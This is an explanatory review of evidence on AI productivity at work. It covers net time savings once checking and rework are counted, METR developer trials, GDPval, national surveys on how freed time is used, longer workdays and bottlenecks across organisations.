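Anthropic's employees thought this work was worth doing. Some of it was fixing what they call papercuts, small defects that people put up with because nobody has time to fix them. These fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in the company's records. Badly organised code slows down everyone who later changes it, so an hour spent tidying it may save many hours that no record of the original task would show. One researcher ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car. Most of those approaches will fail, and by the usual measures they are cheap, low-value work, but one that succeeds may be worth more than the whole month's planned work.

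The argument that people would have done the work before if it had been worth much applies only to those who could have done it and decided against it. One of Anthropic's engineers, who specializes in the parts of software that users never see, built a complex user interface with Claude and said that doing it alone would have been impossible in the time. That engineer effectively had no way to do the task before, just as passengers cannot take a tram before the line opens, so the lack of earlier interfaces is not evidence of what one was worth. The company might have paid a designer to build it, in which case the designer's time gives a better upper limit on its value than the months the engineer would have needed to learn.

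Kwa (2026) argues that the gains are large, in a personal analysis that others at METR disagree with. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. Using the same square-root measure of value as in METR's example, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Under the same assumptions, the old-task measure would give 1.8 and the new-task measure 4.5.

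The figure of 2.8 barely changes when Kwa varies how easily code can substitute for other research work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, and to about two if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. METR's early-2025 trial suggests roughly that increase in lines, though with a wide margin of error. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

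Kwa treats "barely useful code" as one of the few things that could bring the true figure below two. The examples come from METR, and include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. But choosing to do such a task implies a minimum value for it as well as a maximum. If AI makes the task less than 25 times faster, and a sensible person still chooses it over the core code they could have written by hand in the same time, then each hour of work AI replaces must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core work.

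That floor is very low, and it holds only if people choose sensibly. Kwa concedes that they may not, because writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be. An engineer who builds a dashboard for fun during work hours gains something from it, but the employer may not.

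## How much time does AI save once checking and correcting are counted?

A chat transcript shows only part of the time that a task takes with AI. The user has to explain the task, which is slow when relevant facts, such as a client's dislike of pie charts, are not in any file. The user then waits for the draft and checks it against its sources. A flawed draft needs correcting, and a bad one has to be discarded, which leaves the whole task still to do. The user misses some errors, which a colleague or client finds later.

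### A formula for the net saving

Let $H$ be the time the task takes by hand, $P$ the time spent writing instructions, $L$ the time spent waiting and $V$ the time spent checking. Let $w$ be the success rate, the chance that the draft is good enough to use, and $R$ the time it takes to put right a draft that isn't. On average,

$$\text{net saving} = H - (P + L + V) - (1-w)R$$

The gross saving is just $H - L$. If the worker has to redo every failed draft from scratch, then $R = H$ and the net saving becomes $wH - (P+L+V)$. Delegating then saves time only if

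$$w > \frac{P+L+V}{H}$$

Suppose the insurance analyst delegates a three-hour report on an unfamiliar kind of policy. The system returns a draft in ten minutes, for a gross saving of 170 minutes, or 94%. But the analyst also spends 15 minutes on instructions and 45 on checking, which brings the total to 70 minutes, and only 30% of such drafts are usable. Redoing the other 70% by hand adds an average of 126 minutes per report, so the expected time is 196 minutes, 16 more than if the analyst had written the report without AI. The analyst saves time only if more than 39% of drafts are usable, and at 80% the net saving is 74 minutes. If the analyst could fix a bad draft in half an hour instead of redoing it, even the 30% success rate would save 89 minutes.

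*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), calculates how much time AI saves on professional work once reviewing and redoing its drafts are counted. Experts from 44 occupations set tasks from their own jobs and judged AI systems' attempts against a human expert's. In the 220 tasks used for the calculation, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a draft. The researchers counted a draft as a success only if the grader preferred it to the human version, and assumed that the expert otherwise redid the task.

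| Model | Success rate | Speed-up before review | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o needed little more than a minute per task, which saved the expert nearly 403 minutes before review and corrections were counted. After reviewing the output and redoing the work that failed, the expert lost about an hour per task. Review takes 27% as long as doing the task, so a model must succeed on roughly 27% of tasks for the expert to break even. o4-mini's success rate is only slightly higher than that.

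These figures understate the time saved in one respect, because they assume that an expert redoes any draft judged worse than a colleague's. Few professionals would do that. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions and the harm from the roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures that experts called catastrophic. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, recalculates the GPT-5 figure without assuming a full redo. If every failed draft were trivial to fix, the speed-up would be 3.6 times. Even a perfect, instant model would reach only 3.7 times if an expert still spent 109 minutes reading each draft.

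Success rates have risen since then, but they depend heavily on the type of work and how it is judged. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a benchmark in which AI agents attempt whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent's work matched a paid professional's on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and on 15.8% by mid-2026. At that rate, if a client had to redo the failures from scratch, delegating would save time only if briefing and checking took less than about a sixth of the project's time. In software, METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Using the test pass rate as $w$ in the formula would therefore overstate the time saved.

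### Errors that somebody else finds

A worker can always finish sooner by not checking the AI's output. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI system to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One finds and corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it, and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes more, but someone will still have to deal with the two wrong figures.

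Lijo calculates how long corrections can take before they cancel the time saved, using a published experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but produced about 25 more wrong answers per hundred, so AI saves time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later takes less than 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade-off.

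In software, colleagues do much of the checking and correcting when they review changes to the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined work records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews also took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers reviewers' work, which most trials leave out.

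Outside software, the evidence on rework comes mostly from surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the results. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* cites a study by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. The study found that long reviews of AI-written content offset much of the time that employees said they had saved. The column also cites CNBC figures on *workslop*, AI-written work that looks finished but has too little substance to be useful. About 40% of it came from colleagues of the same rank and at least 16% from people higher up. Commercial interest could bias such results in either direction, because a firm that sells help with AI gains from showing that AI is useful and also from showing that customers are using it badly. The surveys are decent evidence that rework is common, but they are not reliable enough to quantify it.

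### METR's developer trials

The best-known test of net savings is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to be done with AI allowed or forbidden. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported their own working times, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

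Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent some writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls losing some of the speed-up to repeatedly fixing the same small coding-style errors, many of which stored instructions would have prevented.

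The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo reanalysed the public data on the 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% when averaging the proportional changes and 24% when comparing total hours. With a method better suited to a sample of 16 people, the interval for the 19% figure just includes zero. The data also can't show whether AI slowed down most tasks, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. They are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The finding that developers overestimated AI's benefit is more secure, because the gap between their impression and the measured effect was about 40 percentage points.

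*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and had decided by February 2026 that the design no longer worked. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It cut the time by an estimated 4% among the 47 newcomers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

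According to METR (2026), the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 80% of the time on four of them and 10% on the rest. The average saving is 38%. If the developer leaves those four out of the trial, it measures a saving of 10%, even if the remaining tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

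Developers may be reluctant to work without AI even if it saves them little time. Those in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time, and people may prefer a tool because it makes work less tiring. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. METR concludes that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

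Time saved is also hard to measure when a developer works with several agents at once. A developer might spend five minutes briefing an agent, work on something unrelated for an hour while it runs, and come back for ten minutes to check the result. The task took 75 minutes by the clock but only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. In the formula, $L$ falls to zero if the developer can use the wait for other work, but not if switching between the two slows both down. Participants told METR that such hours were difficult to report. A trial that times tasks one by one can also miss the main benefit of agents, which is that several tasks can move forward together.

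A small pilot in November 2026 avoided some of these difficulties. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants did not have to give up AI and did not choose the task, and the program's running time is an objective measure of the result. But the pilot compares two models, so it cannot show how much time either saves compared with working by hand.

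### Trials in other workplaces

Other randomised trials have mostly found savings, though well below the 80% in Anthropic's analysis of chats. In an early test of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, freelancers with the tool finished a set task 56% faster. The task was to write a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests, so there was little to check and the code didn't have to meet a colleague's standards. A later trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the trial found an average productivity gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. That fits METR's first result, since METR had recruited senior developers who knew their code well.

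The largest of these experiments on office work tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings, in 66 firms. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the experiment with the firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that, over six months, people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. Averaged over everyone given access, including those who hardly used it, the saving was 1.3 hours a week. The lower figure is the better guide to what an employer gets by buying Copilot for all its staff. Workers also finished documents moderately faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

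People with Copilot do not seem to have saved time on email by neglecting messages. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, found that they replied to as many conversations as colleagues without Copilot, and somewhat sooner. The software records show that they spent less time in the email program, but not whether recipients had to write back to ask what a reply meant.

Work done with AI can also take longer but be better. In a trial summarised by Lijo, physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. A forecast based on time savings would count this as a loss.

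### Which way does each kind of evidence err?

| Evidence | What it tends to miss | Usual error in the net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Small delays and repairs that people forget | Too high, with exceptions |
| Times estimated by an AI model | Work outside the transcript, and a specialist's own speed | Too high |
| Activity logs | Whether the extra output is useful, and who corrects it | Too high for counts of output, unclear for hours |
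| Randomised trials | Tasks and people that drop out, and errors found later | Too low if keen users drop out, too high if errors surface later |

Self-reports usually overstate AI's benefit, but not always. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that freelancers in the first Copilot trial estimated their gain at about 35%, when the measured figure was 56%. Estimates also vary with rank. Platformer reports that in a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by the AI consulting firm Section, two-thirds of ordinary employees said AI saved them no more than two hours a week, while over 40% of executives said it saved them more than eight. Executives may use AI for different tasks, or their staff may be checking the output. Asking about value instead of speed, as METR did in its 2026 survey, produces lower figures but still relies on people's impressions.

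AI models can estimate time savings for many tasks because nobody has to time the work, but a little unseen work can change the estimates a great deal. In Anthropic's sample, 17 minutes of checking outside the chat would cut the saving on the average 84-minute task from 80% to 60%.

METR's study of its own staff's coding transcripts had a similar gap. It counted people as active only in ten-minute windows in which they typed something, so half an hour of silently reading code could count as no time. Several of the staff also estimated their own speed-ups, and every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using only merged code. This leaves out rejected drafts, but also the time reviewers spent on them.

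Randomised trials remain the best evidence on the people and tasks that stay in them. Lijo recommends also having someone who doesn't know which work involved AI check the finished products for errors. The calculation could then include both the time and the errors.

### What better models change

A higher success rate raises the net saving directly, and it also gives people a reason to check less. Lijo models checking as a search in which a careful reader takes an average of $\kappa$ minutes to find an error if there is one. If a fraction $q$ of drafts contain an error, and an error that gets through costs $c$ minutes later on, the best time to spend checking is

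$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

and zero once $q$ falls below $q^\dagger$. With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, the threshold is about 0.85%. A model that is wrong 30% of the time calls for about 18 minutes of checking, and one that is wrong 3% of the time for about six.

For a worker who follows this rule, a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate until the model's error rate drops below the threshold. Until then, the share of finished work that contains an error stays at 0.85%, because the worker checks less as the model improves. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below the threshold would require thoroughly checking 352 drafts in a row and finding no errors.

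People may not adjust their checking smoothly as AI improves. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, a small improvement in the AI can make a worker switch abruptly from checking its output to trusting it completely. Lijo found a similar pattern when one AI model reviewed financial briefs written by another. The reviewer nearly always checked every figure or none. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. Checking can also waste time. In another part of the experiment, the reviewer checked 20 drafts line by line and found nothing to correct, and the two models together took 3.2 times as long as the reviewing model took to write the briefs alone.

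As models improve, people also hand over longer tasks, which are harder to get right and to check. In GDPval, success rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Most of the staff Anthropic surveyed in 2025 said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work and the rest needed supervision.

Suppose a better model gets the analyst's three-hour report right 95% of the time, and the analyst spends only 45 minutes on instructions, waiting and checking. Even if the analyst has to redo failed reports from scratch, the average net saving is 126 minutes, or 70%. This encourages the analyst to delegate a 40-hour market study. Briefing the model takes two hours and checking its work takes eight, and in 40% of cases an early mistake means redoing half the study. The average net saving is 22 hours, which is much more time than before but a smaller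 share (55%) of the time the work would have taken by hand.

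## What do workers do with the time that AI frees?

An analyst who saves 75 minutes on a report can write more reports, do other work, improve the report, rest at the desk or go home early. These uses differ in their effects on output and welfare, and in who benefits.

| Use of the freed time | Measured output | Welfare | Who gains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same work | GDP rises if clients buy the extra reports | Rises | The employer |
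| Other work | GDP rises if the work helps to produce something that sells | Depends on the work | Usually the employer |
| A better report | GDP rises only if the client pays more or statisticians adjust for quality | Rises | The client |
| Rest during paid hours | No change | Rises | The worker |
| Shorter hours on the same pay | GDP unchanged, output per hour rises | Rises | The worker |
| Shorter hours on less pay | GDP unchanged, output per hour rises | Falls for a worker who wanted the hours | The employer |

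The worker or firm that first benefits from the saved time may not keep the benefit. Competition between insurers can lower the price of a report until clients get most of the benefit, and a manager who notices an idle analyst can assign more work. Payroll records also don't capture some of the ways workers use freed time. If an analyst leaves at four but is contracted until five, the records still show the full hours, so measured output per hour stays the same.

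### Time saved and output in Korea

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers aged 15 to 64 online in May and June 2025 to measure how workers use the time AI saves. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours each task took. Suh and Oh compared that change with the hours respondents spent working, excluding breaks and idle time.

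Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including nonusers, the reduction was 1.4%. About half of the users saved hardly any time, some saved more than 20%, and a few lost time. A single task accounted for roughly 70% of a typical user's saving.

Suh and Oh asked users to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was practically zero (0.008). Users' *on-the-job leisure*, or rest during paid hours, rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time at work. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gain mainly as leisure, because a salaried employee with a fixed quota has little reason to exceed it. People who saved more time were also slightly more satisfied with their jobs, even at the same level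 of output. The average time saving of 3.8% went with a rise in satisfaction of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

The correlation has another possible explanation. Suppose AI doubles the speed of two consultants who each wrote ten reports a month. The first still writes ten, and says that her hours have halved and her output is unchanged. The second uses all the freed time to write ten more, and says that he has saved no time and his output has doubled. In the data, the consultant who saved more time produced less, because a question about weekly hours measures only the freed time that workers don't spend on more work. With enough people like the second consultant, the correlation could be zero or negative even if output had risen considerably.

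Some respondents may instead have reported how much less time the same amount of work takes, in which case the result is more informative. Suh and Oh estimate that each extra 1% of time saved was associated with no change in output (95% confidence interval roughly −0.3% to 0.3%). If people had put all the saved time back into the same work, the estimate would be about 1%. Errors in people's reports of their time savings bias the result towards zero, but they would have to shrink it by about two thirds to hide an effect that large.

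Users also spent less of the saved time on leisure than Suh and Oh's conclusion suggests. If users work for at least four-fifths of their time at work, resting for all the time they saved would have raised on-the-job leisure by more than three percentage points. It rose by 1.3 points, so users rested for roughly a third to two-fifths of the time they saved. A leisure share of that size in the Hensher equation would substantially reduce the employer's gain but not eliminate it.

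The output figures are doubtful. Of the users surveyed, 36.1% said their output had fallen. About 40% of this group said the reason was that they weren't used to the tools, but 36.1% is still surprisingly high, and some respondents may have counted only what they produced without AI's help.

In June 2026, the same economists and a colleague published a second report on the survey, *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?") (Suh, Oh and Yoon, 2026). They warn that the output figures are self-reported and may reflect measurement error and biased perceptions. They estimate that the time savings could have raised productivity by 1.0%, but treat this as an upper bound because it assumes that workers put all the saved time back into production.

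The June report also compares groups of workers. For each percentage point of time saved, self-employed people raised their output by 1.0 point more than employees did, and professionals raised theirs by 0.7 points more than office workers. The result for self-employed people fits the idea that incentives matter, since they keep what they earn from extra work. Younger workers and heavy users of AI also had larger gains than others. But these are differences from a reference group whose own estimate was −0.8, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A self-employed person who otherwise resembled that group would gain only about 0.3 points of output for each point of time saved.

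One result in the same analysis is hard to reconcile with the leisure explanation. In Suh and Oh's model, workers whose hours respond little to pay are the most likely to take their gains as leisure. But in the June report, workers whose hours respond more to pay turned less of their saved time into output, by about 0.8 points.

Suh and colleagues offer four reasons why output has not followed time savings: people use AI for isolated tasks, firms keep their old procedures, slow stages elsewhere hold up production, and workers get little reward for producing more, so they may take the saved time as leisure. They point out that 51.8% of workers had used AI for their jobs but only 9.6% of firms had adopted it in 2024, so most users were fitting it into procedures that nobody had redesigned. Weak rewards can also affect quality. They cite an experiment with professional illustrators in which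 AI improved the quality they achieved in a given time but made further effort less worthwhile. Many stopped earlier, and some produced worse pictures as a result.

### Other tasks and new tasks in Denmark

Danish workers reported similar savings but rarely said they used the time to rest. The working paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* put the average saving among users of AI chatbots at 3% of working time (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). Its March 2026 revision is titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026).

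The study covers 11 occupations that AI is especially likely to affect, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024, with about 25,000 complete responses each time. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to payroll records that run until December 2024. The data are therefore at least two years old and describe chatbot use before agents that could complete long tasks became common.

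Of the users, 85% said they moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had made faster, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer, and the figures count people, not hours. Someone who spent ten saved minutes on another task and fifty on a break could truthfully report both. Workers may also be reluctant to admit to resting, just as business travellers exaggerate how much they work on trains. The Korean survey reduced this problem by asking how many hours people actually worked instead of what they did with the time they saved. The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest, though the Danish answers make it unlikely that most users simply rest.

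Some of the other work exists only because of AI. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks in workplaces that did at least one of the following: encourage chatbots, provide them, or offer training. The share was 8% where employers did none of these. Generating content, such as drafts and ideas, made up 42% of the new AI-related tasks. Another 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace.

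Not all of these tasks add to output. A marketing assistant who uses a saved hour to write more product descriptions may help sell more products. But many teachers reported new work detecting homework that students had written with AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and then spends it looking for AI-written essays, the pupils may learn no more than before.

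Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and recorded hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Comparing changes removes the effect of permanent differences between the two groups. Users' average earnings and hours hardly changed relative to those of non-users. The 2025 version of the paper ruled out effects larger than 1%, and the 2026 version ruled out effects larger than 2%. The estimates were close to zero even for daily users and for people who reported large benefits.

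The payroll data are good evidence that users did not convert their whole 3% saving into shorter recorded hours or receive all of it as higher pay, because a 3% change would have been large enough to detect. If they had taken a third of the saving as shorter hours, the change would have been only 1%, which could have gone undetected in the later version. The data also would not show salaried staff leaving early without telling payroll.

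The study doesn't measure what the workers produced. Its financial data on firms end in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could not tell whether users produced more, with the gain going to employers or customers. They did find that people who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to affect the average. People often change jobs for better pay, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

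American workers do not seem to be asking for much of the gain either. According to the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, only 14% of the workers who perceived the largest productivity gains said AI had made them more likely to ask for a raise, and that group was 6% of the sample.

### A few workers save most of the hours

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, 20,275 of whom were working, conducted between June and August 2026. Among the workers, 45% used AI for work at least once a month and 33% said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. When the researchers valued each hour by household income, the 10% of workers with the most valuable savings accounted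 for 68% of the total value.

It is hard to infer how saved time is used from surveys that count every user equally, because some users may save far more time than others. Suppose ten users each save an hour a week and spend it on other tasks, while one user saves ten hours and takes them all as leisure. Over 90% of users spend their saved time on other work, but half of the saved hours go to leisure. To calculate how much saved time goes into production, researchers would need to know what the people who save the most time do with it.

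These estimates are self-reported, and errors matter most among the workers who report the largest savings, since eight hours a week is a whole working day. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports smaller savings than the Northeastern survey. Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four hours, and 15% said more than that. In the Northeastern survey, about a fifth of monthly users reported saving at least eight hours, although one would expect monthly users to save less than weekly ones. Northeastern recruited its respondents online without random sampling, and weighting the answers to match the population may not have corrected for an excess of AI enthusiasts.

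Total savings are growing, but mainly because more people use AI. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that self-reported time savings rose from 1.6% of all American work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of employed adults who used generative AI for work in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the first share by the second gives a saving of about 5.6% of an average user's hours in both periods, even though the models had become far more capable. Perhaps later adopters had less use for AI, or perhaps people who work faster also take on more and no longer notice a saving.

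Employers seem to expect some of that extra work. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. AI may not explain the whole gap, because many workplaces where it is common are technology firms under strong competitive pressure. But the pattern is consistent with workers using saved time to rest only until managers raise their targets. Transport economists made a similar argument when they proposed ignoring leisure when valuing faster business trips.

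Surveys by software companies disagree about how workers use the time AI saves. Hubstaff's *AI Is Saving Employees Time, but Employers Aren't Getting the Capacity* (2026) claims that the time saved neither relieves employees nor produces the additional output employers expect. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, written for Fortune, describes Zoom research in which workers use the time to run errands and exercise during the working day. Both companies sell software for managing or carrying out office work, so neither is a disinterested source.

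### Do AI users work longer days?

If AI makes extra work more productive, or makes it easier for employers to demand extra work, people could end up working longer even though each task takes less time. GDP would then rise partly because of the extra hours, and a forecaster who attributed the whole increase to labour productivity would overstate the productivity gain.

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found signs of longer working hours in occupations more exposed to AI. They used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which about 124,000 people outside the technology sector recorded how they had spent a single day. They scored each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one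 at the 25th. Over the full 20 years, and for AI in general, the corresponding difference was 2.25 hours, which fell by about half when the researchers compared each occupation only with itself over time.

The comparison around ChatGPT's release is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of users with non-users, because few people expected the release and workers could not have chosen their occupations in response to it. But the study measures which jobs AI could affect, not who used it, and other changes in 2023 could have affected the same jobs. The estimate is also implausibly large for an effect of chatbot use. Suppose use in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, which is generous given that only 28% of employed adults used generative AI in a typical week in late 2024. If the longer hours came only from users, each would have had to work 12.5 more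 hours a week.

However, AI could lengthen the working day even for workers who don't use it. Jiang and colleagues found that when many people began working remotely in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring. An employer who can see when staff are active can demand more of them even if no task has become faster. Hours also rose more where workers had little bargaining power or firms faced strong competition, so the researchers argue that much of the gain went to employers and consumers. But wages were higher in more exposed occupations, so workers may have received some of the gain.

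The Danish payroll records show no such increase. An extra 3.75 hours is over 9% of a 40-hour week, far above the 2% that Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out for actual users. Part of the difference may be unpaid evening work, which diaries include but payroll records may omit. Unlike the American diaries, the Danish study identifies who used AI, but the diaries are a better record of what people did all day.

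The most widely reported figure comes from *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), published in late October by ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring employees. According to *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026), analysts examined the activity of over 9,100 employees at more than 450 companies between April and September. The average workday was 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for heavy users, a difference of 48 to 90 minutes.

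This comparison cannot show that AI lengthened anyone's day. Employees with too much work have more reason to stay late and to try AI, and senior staff may do more of both regardless of how the tools affect their hours. An earlier ActivTrak report, summarised in HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak*, found a difference of only eight minutes between users and non-users.

It is also unclear how much of the extra time is work. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports a longer workday *span*, which seems to mean the time between the first and last activity of the day. Someone who goes to the gym at three and answers email at eight has a longer span but may not do any more work. The article also mentions research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggesting that people with AI take on more tasks and extend their hours, which would be an increase in work.

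ActivTrak's other analysis, from March 2026, has a better design because it compares the same 10,584 users for 180 days before and after they adopted AI. According to Fortune (2026), no category of activity took less time afterwards, time spent on email roughly doubled, and the average uninterrupted work session became 9% shorter. However, Williams (2026) notes in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* that the average workday had shortened slightly across the company's whole sample of 163,638 employees.

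A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes unless it includes a similar group that didn't adopt AI. Someone may start using AI when they are promoted or join a large project, and would have received more email anyway. In the randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had a comparison group, the assistant reduced the time people spent on email. Copilot is only one product, but the trial is a strong reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling in ActivTrak's data.

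## Do one worker's savings add up across an organisation or an economy?

An insurance analyst may spend all the time AI saves on writing more reports, as a growth forecast assumes. The insurer still gains nothing if the reports then wait for a committee that reads only three a week, and it may be worse off if eight colleagues feel obliged to read them too. The committee is a *bottleneck*, a slow stage of work that limits total output however fast the other stages become. The colleagues' reading is *crowding*, in which one person's extra output uses up other people's time.

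### How much a slow stage costs

Suppose a task takes a share $s$ of working time and AI makes it $\beta$ times faster. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the elasticity of substitution between that task and all the other work. If people divide their time sensibly, Cunningham gives the new output as a multiple of the old by

$$\frac{y'}{y} = \left((1-s) + s\,\beta^{\varepsilon-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

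Suppose a task that fills 10% of the day becomes five times faster. With an elasticity of two, output is 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times its old level, a gain of 40%. If the tasks are perfect complements, so that each report needs a fixed amount of everything else, the elasticity is zero and output is 1/(0.9 + 0.1/5) times its old level, a gain of 8.7%. The formula divides by zero at an elasticity of exactly one, but as the elasticity approaches one the result approaches $\beta^s$, here $5^{0.1}$, a gain of 17.5%. Forecasts based on Hulten's theorem use this middle case.

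The three answers move further apart as AI gets faster:

| Speed-up on 10% of time | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8.7% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 40% |
| 25 times | 10.6% | 18.1% | 38.0% | 240% |
| Instant | 11.1% | 23.5% | no limit | no limit |

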